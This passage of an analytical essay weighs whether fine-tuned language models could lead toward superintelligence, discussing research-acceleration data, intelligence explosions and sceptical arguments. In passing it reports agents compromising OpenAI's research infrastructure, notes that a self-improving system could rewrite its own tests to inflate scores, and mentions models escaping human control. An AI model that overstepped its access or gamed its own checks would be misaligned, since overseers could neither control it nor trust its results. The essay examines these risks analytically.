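For the Riemann case in the first row, the best people should be compared with Alpöge and Claude together, not with Claude alone. The invariant subspace and spanning-tree results are clearer evidence of what the models can do. None of these results shows that AI would outperform the best people on a randomly chosen problem, because companies announce the problems they solve, and P versus NP, the more famous relative of VP ≠ VNP, is still open.

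The results also fall short of Genewein and colleagues' standard of reliably outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. A person and a model arguably did something comparable when they resolved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, after generations of mathematicians had failed for 167 years. But one success doesn't establish reliability, and the standard covers far more than number theory.

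The better the ability transfers to other tasks, the more the first row matters. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams raises the possibility that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because it is hard to test whether a wedding plan is good. The two views differ on how much of what people care about can be made testable, and on whether skill acquired on testable problems carries over to the rest.

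The bottom row is the hardest to interpret. Political strategy is hard to learn because it has no quick and trusted check, and for the same reason it would be hard to tell if a model had become better at it than any person. The row therefore doesn't show that models have failed at these tasks, and progress on them may not follow the pattern of mathematics.

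## Language models as builders of their successors

A language model doesn't have to be good at political strategy to help build a system that is. The successor question is about this kind of help, whatever the new system's design. A coding agent could write programs and run experiments for LeCun's world models or Sutton's OaK, just as it can for the next chatbot.

This indirect route is a chain of four steps:

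1. The model completes research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results.
2. Researchers therefore get more done overall.
3. They find better methods sooner than they would have without the model.
4. Developers use these methods to build a stronger system.

If the stronger system is also better at research, the process can repeat. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the end point, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Language models could help build their successors without this autonomy, because people could keep directing the research. The process differs from training a model only on its own output, the case some mathematical proofs address, because experiments add information that the model didn't have.

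### Tasks that resist automation

Speeding up most of a job can speed up the whole job surprisingly little. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes:

0.2 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.28

The whole job therefore goes about 3.6 times faster (1/0.28). Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speedup to a factor of five.

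| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

In the 80% example, the work that AI doesn't speed up grows from 20% to 71% of the total time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts the same effect, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

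Choosing what to work on seems to be one of those tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar pattern at Anthropic. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, but research taste, or judging which ideas are worth pursuing, was still among the hardest parts of research for AI.

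The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers will keep working the same way. If experiments become easy to set up, a researcher can test ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one, although this takes more computing power.

### Experiments limited by compute

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If only the search for methods speeds up, it has to go three times as fast to double the total:

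before: 1 + 1 = 2

after: 1 + 3 = 4

Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

With a fixed amount of experiment compute, tripling the rate of discovering new methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times the labour. These figures depend on the formula used. If experiment compute mattered twice as much as labour, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times the labour.

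In this formula, more labour always helps, though by less and less, whereas in the 80% example no amount of AI labour can raise the gain above fivefold. It isn't clear which is closer to real AI research, and the answer greatly affects how far automation could go.

Companies can also interrupt the chain themselves. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July, around the time it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. But researchers allocated more computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore redirect research without slowing it much.

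### Diminishing returns

Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the company's research speed. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months. If each takes three times as much work, they take 18 months and 27 months.

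The first case is an intelligence explosion, an idea associated with the mathematician I. J. Good. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises it as AI that makes itself smarter faster as it gets smarter. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in one of METR's *Notes*, discuss a paper in which economists have begun to model whether real feedback could be strong enough for this. In the second case there is no explosion, but each generation is still stronger than the last and arrives sooner than it would have without AI's help. So even if diminishing returns rule out an explosion, language models could still lead to superintelligence indirectly, by helping to build their successors.

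### How often research agents succeed

OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence on the first step of the chain. Its second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, which runs a model after training.

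A rise from 23% to 46% can matter more than it seems to. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, delegating it and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The researcher's average time per task is then:

March: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours

October: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

Delegation saves about 6% of the researcher's time at the March rate and about 29% at the October rate. The half hour is invented, and a failed attempt may still produce something useful, but the example shows why agents can quickly go from hardly worth using to clearly worth using.

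The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. The success rate also depends on which tasks they choose. It rises as researchers learn which tasks suit agents, even if the agents don't improve, and it can fall if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents get better. Success is also difficult to judge. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed at least one human intervention.

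By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were as productive as a researcher's, total labour would have roughly quadrupled, which is the bottom of Cotra's range for doubling progress. But nobody has established how the two compare. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown considerably.

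Estimates of how much faster individual researchers work are even less certain. METR noted in July 2026 that Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of around four times, while METR's own survey gave around two. It added that both sources urged great caution. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that put the gain at about twelve times with newer internal models.

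### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

The pretraining losses of OpenAI's models provide evidence about the last step of the chain. In November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 base models, all tested on the same text, which came from OpenAI's own codebase and was held back from training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

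The figure measures how well base models predict one kind of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, so it doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful for research. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models' capabilities are growing seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes don't show the same break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

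The loss also doesn't show what caused the improvement. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have done any research. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the loss fell steeply partly because earlier progress was delayed, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

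Pachocki (2026) gives a further reason for tracking the loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argues that most other AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is almost the opposite of the view that better training produces only better completions. If he is right, research that only improves next-token prediction could still contribute a great deal to a successor.

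### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

METR also looked for the combined effect of the whole chain at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

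The index mostly reflects well-specified tasks, the kind AI is already best at. The estimate of AI's share is also hard for outsiders to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

The acceleration could plausibly have come from training models to reason rather than from coding agents. Commenting on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI also found that the general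 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

Under this explanation, AI may now be doing useful research, but a doubled pace alone is not evidence that it is. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the present pace to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

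### Newport's objection

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If it is, he argues, many key technical innovations are still missing, and scaling up language models won't supply them. He accuses the AI companies of avoiding this problem by claiming that their models will work out the missing parts. He calls recursive self-improvement, an idea from the 1960s, a "rhetorical crutch" that now lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without dealing with the technical details.

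Newport is right that "the AI will solve it" can fill any gap in an argument. Someone who can't name the missing innovations can't estimate how hard they are to find, and a model that debugs training code may be of little help in finding them. An agent's success rate on three-hour tasks is weak evidence about whether it can make discoveries that might take a whole field decades.

But the companies' claim is more specific than he suggests. In its essay, Anthropic presents benchmarks and internal data as evidence that AI is already speeding up its work, but adds, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." It also warns that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic doesn't identify the missing innovations either, but because its claim is this cautious, measurements can support or weaken it. The new algorithm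 for minimum spanning trees also shows that a model can supply the main ideas for a long-sought result, although checking an algorithm is much easier than testing whether a new AI design works at scale.

Newport also writes that AI includes more than language models, and that many of the most impressive systems, such as those that play games or study proteins, have very little to do with language models. This helps the case for the indirect route, because if superintelligence comes from such systems, the limits of language models matter less than their ability to help people build them.

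### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. He distinguishes the use of AI to improve AI from the runaway acceleration that many people expect to follow. He found a gap between benchmark-based time horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google, which supports this distinction because a forecast based on benchmarks would overestimate how much research the models can take over. In nostalgebraist's reading of the data, each company sped up once and then kept to a roughly steady pace. This also supports the distinction, because the pace would keep rising in an explosion.

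Narayanan explains how large gains on tasks could have modest effects overall. He argues that people can delegate a task without fully automating it, and automate many tasks without automating the whole process. Even automating the whole process need not make progress faster, let alone explosive. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who all rely on similar models will end up with similar ideas.

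Cotra replies that AI's contribution may be growing even if research holds steady at twice its earlier pace. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic now needs roughly a tenfold gain in labour. If the acceleration compounds, which is very uncertain, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. By the same reasoning, AI's contribution can grow rapidly while diminishing returns offset most of it, as Naam would expect.

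Mowshowitz's reply, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), cites METR's finding of no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Naam's view, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and a bottleneck may become visible only after the work around it has sped up.

People who expect language models to build their successors predict rapid progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the odds that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, despite having argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness at work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by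 March 2028, but says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Even if Naam is right about all these dates, that doesn't show that fine-tuning can't lead toward superintelligence. If language models only let researchers find in twenty years what would otherwise have taken forty, there would be no intelligence explosion, but fine-tuning would still have brought superintelligence closer.

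## What a negative answer would have to show

Naam's argument, like many of the best sceptical arguments, is about speed. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks they show at most that superintelligence will arrive more slowly, be less powerful and more uneven, and change the world more gradually than enthusiasts expect. A negative answer makes the much stronger claim that fine-tuning a next-token predictor doesn't lead toward superintelligence at all, which a list of current models' weaknesses can't establish.

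### Seven requirements

Someone who gives the negative answer has to:

1. say which systems the claim covers
2. say what would count as superintelligence, in terms that someone could measure
3. name a capacity that these systems lack
4. show that superintelligence needs this capacity
5. show that no feasible fine-tuning supplies it
6. show that no surrounding system supplies it, and that the model can't help people build a successor that has it
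7. explain the results that such systems have already achieved

The five premises of the original argument cover the middle of this list but leave both definitions open. Unless the class of systems is fixed in advance, a sceptic can exclude each success after it happens. If a sceptic says that language models could never find a certain proof, and a fine-tuned model then finds it using a proof checker, the sceptic might reply that the combination isn't a language model. That is a fair reply to the model question, but it gives no reason to doubt that the combination could go on to do more.

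A short theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows why a measurable target is needed. If a critic can decide how much each task in a fixed set counts toward a system's average score, the lowest average the critic can produce is the system's score on its worst task. For example, a system that scores 0.95 on nine tasks and 0.1 on a tenth averages 0.865 if all ten count equally, but 0.1 if only the tenth counts. So nobody can use an average to affirm or deny that a system is generally intelligent without saying which tasks count and by how much. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows for some exceptions but doesn't specify how many. Anyone who chooses the tasks after seeing the results can always find a failure or a success to support their view.

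A sceptic also has to specify how much training and sampling counts as "feasible" in the fifth requirement. The pass@k experiments showed that a model that fails a problem in a thousand attempts may solve it in a million.

### Four strengths of "no"

People who answer "no" may mean quite different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A proof or a law of nature that covers every system in the class and assumes nothing false about real ones |
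| Impossible with known methods | Repeated failure of the best methods on large budgets, and a reason to expect more of the same |
| Too costly | A measured relation between cost and ability, extended as far as superintelligence and compared with what anyone could spend |
| Possible, but not the main cause | Comparisons that separate what fine-tuned models contribute from the contributions of people, tools, computing power and other designs |

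In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the strongest of these claims, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible because people, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They emphasize non-ergodic environments, in which even a very long record of the past doesn't reveal the range of what may happen next. If they are right, the design of the machine makes no difference, so their argument would apply to systems and successors as well as models.

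It still has to show that superintelligence needs such a model. People also act in open-ended environments, using rough predictions that they correct as they go. Landgrebe and Smith also reject a common argument for the other side, which relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But even if that principle is false, we only lose one reason to think that machines can match people, and it doesn't follow that they can't.

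They answer the evidence from benchmarks by pointing out that test questions leak into training data, many tests are badly made, and companies optimise for them. These are real problems. But their paper, dated 9 October 2026, came before the proofs of November and December, and leaked answers can't explain those proofs because nobody had the answers to leak.

The claim about known methods is easier to defend. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement levels off, that models are unreliable judges of their own work, and that the changes they make to themselves are superficial. It cites a 2023 study in which models stopped improving their own text after a few rounds of revision, and a 2024 study in which they often failed to correct a mistake even when told where it was. Both studies predate most of the reinforcement learning behind current models,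 which illustrates a weakness of the claim. Because it covers only known methods, it can be true when written and irrelevant two years later.

A technology that is possible in principle can still stall because it costs too much. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who studies machine learning security, gives the example of the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, to about 4%. Within five more years it had halved, and it never recovered, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend to predict bases on the Moon would have been wrong. Carlini worries that progress in language models has also depended on spending ever more money.

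Worst-case results from complexity theory are not enough to establish the claim about how much computation training requires. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a network with only two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any weights let this network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorem concerns the worst possible set of examples, and real data may be much easier. It does support the more limited claim that training may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

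Someone who makes the weakest claim, that fine-tuned models will not be the main cause of superintelligence, also concedes the most. They can accept that these models will write the code and run the experiments for a superintelligent successor, and so accept that fine-tuning leads toward superintelligence in one of the senses that matter.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

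*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), makes a more ambitious argument from complexity. It claims that creating human-level AI by learning from examples would take an astronomical amount of time and data. This belongs with the claims about required resources, because the paper accepts that human thought is a form of computation and so doesn't claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle.

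They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Her aim is a program A, no larger than some limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

P(A behaves appropriately) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

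Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that people might display in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than a fixed power such as 1/n². Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. Guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia would need only 1.01%, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

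Van Rooij and colleagues argue that she would fail anyway. Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver sees strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to say which. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard. The argument then has five steps:

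1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and give the method its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times, test each program it produces on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
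5. This procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible. So there is no such learning method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. There, a method meant to learn from human behaviour receives labels that may have nothing to do with people. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse, could have produced them. A method that learns nothing about hash functions could still learn a great deal about people.

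The proof's appendix closes this gap by requiring the method to work whatever process produced the data. But that makes it a theorem about learning arbitrary functions, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently. The proof therefore depends on assuming that human behaviour could follow any pattern a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images.

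To show that something must be wrong, Guerzhoy applies the same proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs have learned to classify, or even with the task of telling dark pictures from bright ones by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn the brightness task from a handful of examples, yet the proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

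Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because actual engineers have messier data and more demanding goals than Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's task easier in some ways but harder in another, because her method must handle data that no human would produce. The result is a lower bound only if learning from human data is at least as hard as learning from arbitrary data, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that.

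A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some unlearnable functions. Guerzhoy's answer depends on whether the data include what people write down. If they do, learning may become much easier, as in Malach's theorem about intermediate steps. If they don't, the task may be unreasonable, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, which few people would consider necessary for intelligence.

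Adding a verifier doesn't refute the theorem, because Ingenia can already test any program on new examples. The difficulty is finding a program worth testing. An environment that revealed intermediate steps would change the problem, but even without such an environment, the proof doesn't cover human behaviour.

The theorem also concerns human-like behaviour, whereas superintelligence is about performance, and AlphaZero became superhuman without playing like a person. This gap matters less than the one Guerzhoy found, because an intellect that surpassed people in nearly every domain could presumably imitate them a little better than chance. A valid version of the theorem would therefore be a serious obstacle to learning such an intellect from human data.

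Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour can feasibly be learned. It might still be too hard to learn, but showing this would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Without one, the theorem can't support van Rooij and colleagues' further conclusion that existing systems are "decoys" whose performance can't scale up to human complexity.

### A model that learns only from itself

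Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, starts from the formula for the pretraining loss. Let Q now be the distribution of text that an existing model writes, and R the distribution of a successor trained on that text:

expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q ‖ R)

Training the successor can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when R = Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of the old model. If the old model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the best possible successor does too.

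Real training uses a limited number of samples, which makes this worse. Let V be the chance that two samples from a model differ. If each generation copies the answer frequencies in N samples from the previous one, V is multiplied by 1 − 1/N on average. A model that gives two answers equally often has V = 0.5. With 100 samples per generation, V falls to about 0.18 on average after 100 generations, because rare answers sometimes don't appear in the sample and then never return.

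The argument also has a more general form, the data-processing inequality. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D the available observations, B any background knowledge, and Y whatever a program works out from them. Then:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one thing from another. So thinking longer about old observations cannot give us more information about M than the observations and background knowledge already contain.

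An earlier version of Zenil's paper concluded that a model's quality must collapse if the share of outside data in its training falls toward zero, and it expected the share to fall this way in any increasingly autonomous system. The later version withdraws the conclusion. In its simplest model, each generation mixes a share α of correct outside data with the old model's output, which removes a share α of the remaining error. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations, even though outside data make up only 1% of the latest mixture. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains forever. The outcome depends on the sum of the shares over all generations, so a falling share doesn't by itself imply collapse.

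The assumption that carries the argument is that nothing independent of the model judges its output. A verifier breaks it immediately. Suppose a program keeps only the answers that pass a check and trains the successor on those:

new target(y) = Q(y) × w(y) / Z

Here w(y) is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, and Z rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If the old model was right 10% of the time, the new target is right every time. The ideal successor still copies its training text, but this text is better than the old model's. Zenil accepts this and lists proof checkers, the rules of a game, the measured speed of a program and the results of experiments as ways to escape the argument. All of them work even if people write none of the training data.

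An experiment with simple programs, rather than language models, shows the difference. Zenil hid 48 rules for generating sequences of bits and revealed the first eight bits of each sequence. A search program had 14 rounds to work out each rule. When it added its own predictions to the evidence, it ended with 53.8% accuracy on the following bits, hardly better than guessing. It reached 99.0% when it received the true value of a randomly chosen bit in each round, and 100% when it chose the bit itself. In all three cases, its theory agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement did not show whether it was making progress.

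The size of the improvement is less surprising than it looks, because fourteen well-chosen bits can distinguish 16,384 possibilities and Zenil drew the rules from a collection of only 11,250. The outside information was enough to identify the rule, and the program had to use it well.

The data-processing inequality also has less force in mathematics, where the answer often follows from information a system already has. Zenil gives the example of a list in which a single 1 is hidden among zeros. If the list has 1,024 places, the complete list contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A program with time to inspect only half the list gets 5.5 bits on average, and can get the rest through more computation, without new data. Finzi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from AlphaZero's self-play, because the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to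 describe. They argue that computation can create usable information for a learner with limited computing power.

The warning about who checks the system's progress still stands. The rules of chess determine who wins, but a system that improves itself across all of science would also have to improve its own tests. If it rewrites them, it may raise its scores without becoming more capable. Zenil calls for tests that the system can't simply rewrite in its own favour, which is hard but not impossible to achieve.

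Zenil also tried to measure a missing capacity in actual language models. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Zenil built a small version covering 177,591 simple programs and compared 26 language models with it on sequences of digits. By design, this version could never trail a certain basic predictor by more than about 3.3 bits in total, whereas the language models trailed it by 4.5 to 128 bits on their worst 24-digit sequences.

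Fine-tuning made little difference on a related measure, where 0 means favouring simple explanations as the ideal method does and 1 means ignoring simplicity. One model with 14 billion weights scored 0.06 as a base model, 0.07 after instruction tuning and 0.11 after training to reason. This is the right kind of test for the fifth requirement, but the base model was already so close to 0 that fine-tuning had little room to improve its score. The comparison also used only one way of presenting the digits. The fourth requirement remains open, since people presumably don't have the ideal method's guarantee either.

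### How the main arguments score

| Argument | Strongest point | Main requirement it doesn't meet |
|---|---|---|
| No concept of truth | A bare model can't check its words against the world | Ruling out systems that can |
| Human text sets a ceiling | Pure imitation averages its sources | Ruling out training on rewards |
| RLVR adds only reliability | Many small models lost more problems than they gained | Explaining the models that learned to solve new ones |
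| Errors compound | Long tasks need very reliable steps | Ruling out systems that repair errors |
| Frozen weights | Some skills need practice, not notes | Ruling out later updates and new designs |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Would apply to every machine | Showing that superintelligence needs the models they call impossible |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | States the task and the standard exactly | Showing that the theorem covers human behaviour |
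| Zenil | Identifies what a closed loop lacks | None for closed loops, but Zenil exempts systems with independent checks |

No argument in the table both explains the proofs of 2026 and rules out further progress by the kind of system that produced them. Zenil's argument explains the proofs well because a proof checker is an independent check, but for the same reason it doesn't apply to those systems.

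### No known law, and no proof of "yes"

Carlini compares earlier, failed approaches to AI to trying to reach the Moon by building taller towers and then hot-air balloons. Both get closer to the Moon, but physics explains why neither can reach it. "No such physical law exists for LLMs", Carlini writes. Sceptics instead propose limits that they believe language models can't pass, and the models have passed many of them. Carlini also proposed some, and was fairly certain around 2021 that next-token training would not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs or any internal model of the world.

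Forecasters with good records have made similar mistakes. Williams mentions a 2022 tournament in which they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Carlini therefore asks sceptics to name in advance a specific limit on what models will be able to do, and to say that they were wrong if a model exceeds it.

Carlini's remark counts against the claim that superintelligence by this route is known to be impossible in principle, but not against the claims about known methods or cost. The lack of a disproof also isn't evidence that the answer is "yes". Van Rooij and colleagues cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that possibility in principle is of no practical use.

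The absence of a known law against this route is only weak evidence that the route is open. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody would know of such a law if the route is open, and a 90% chance if it is closed, because the obstacle could easily be one that nobody has found. Someone who initially gave the route a 50% chance of being open should then raise that to only about 51%. The absence would be strong evidence only if researchers would probably have discovered such a law by now if one existed.

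Carlini similarly concedes that anyone who claims to be able to build a box that does everything people can do, only better, has to show that it is possible. Carlini, who joined Anthropic shortly after publishing the essay, still expected some fundamental obstacle to exponential growth in the models' abilities but had no idea what it would be. Carlini also asks whether the burden of proof shifts once a trend has held over six orders of magnitude. Such a trend is real evidence, but only about what it measures, and most available trends measure tasks with checkable answers.

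### What a "yes" must show

A negative answer would have to rule out every way that fine-tuning a next-token predictor could lead toward superintelligence, whereas a positive answer would only require someone to show, and not just describe, one way that works.

Evidence on the model question would have to show that ability grows in domains without automatic checks as well as in those with them. Evidence on the system question would have to show what replaces a verifier in fields such as strategy or management. A modest "yes" to the successor question requires only that models do a substantial part of the research behind a stronger design.

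Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists two of the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. The self-improvement loop has to be closed, so that models can keep producing better models, and it has to amplify itself, so that each generation yields larger improvements than the last. A company whose models help it make steady progress meets neither condition.

People who call superintelligence inevitable have the most to prove. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that such a claim requires a procedure that would find a superintelligent system with feasible resources, and evidence that someone has that procedure. The weaknesses in their theorem don't provide that evidence.

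### Observations that would support "no"

Several possible findings would make a negative answer more credible, though they would not all support the same version of it:

- Over several generations of models, scores on checkable tasks keep rising while experts see no improvement in open-ended work. This would support the claim that known methods can't get there.
- Models trained on checkable problems in many fields get no better at fields left out of the training. This would support the same claim and help to explain the plateau.
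- Each halving of the error rate on hard tasks costs several times more than the last, and better methods stop reducing the cost. This would support the claim that the route is too costly.
- AI agents do most research tasks, but new methods arrive no faster than computing power alone would explain. This would count against the successor route.
- A stronger system appears whose design and development owed little to language models. This would support the claim that they are not the main cause.

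The plateau would have to last, because sceptics have announced plateaus before. In early 2025, Carlini took GPT-4.5 as a possible sign of one, since it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark despite its size. But reasoning models were already improving through reinforcement learning, and a plateau in one kind of training doesn't show that fine-tuning in general has stopped working.

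Detecting a plateau would also take a large test. Suppose experts prefer a model's work to a professional's in 30% of cases. With 50 pieces of work, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so two such tests a year apart could easily miss a real improvement of five points. With 5,000 pieces, the standard error is about 0.65 points, and the same improvement would be obvious. With the small expert tests now available, we can't distinguish a plateau from slow progress.

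### What "no" would mean for catastrophic risk

A negative answer would remove one route to catastrophe, in which developers fine-tune language models until the models, or systems built with their help, surpass people and escape human control. How fully it would remove that route depends on how strong the answer is. If the route is impossible in principle, it is closed permanently. If it is only impossible with known methods or too expensive, a new method or cheaper computing could reopen it. If language models are merely not the main cause of superintelligence, superintelligence could still arrive, with the same dangers.

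Someone who is 90% confident that the answer is "no", but who thinks fine-tuning would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it could lead toward superintelligence, should still put the chance of catastrophe from this route at 1%. Williams argues that because sceptics have no conclusive arguments, the possibility that they are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

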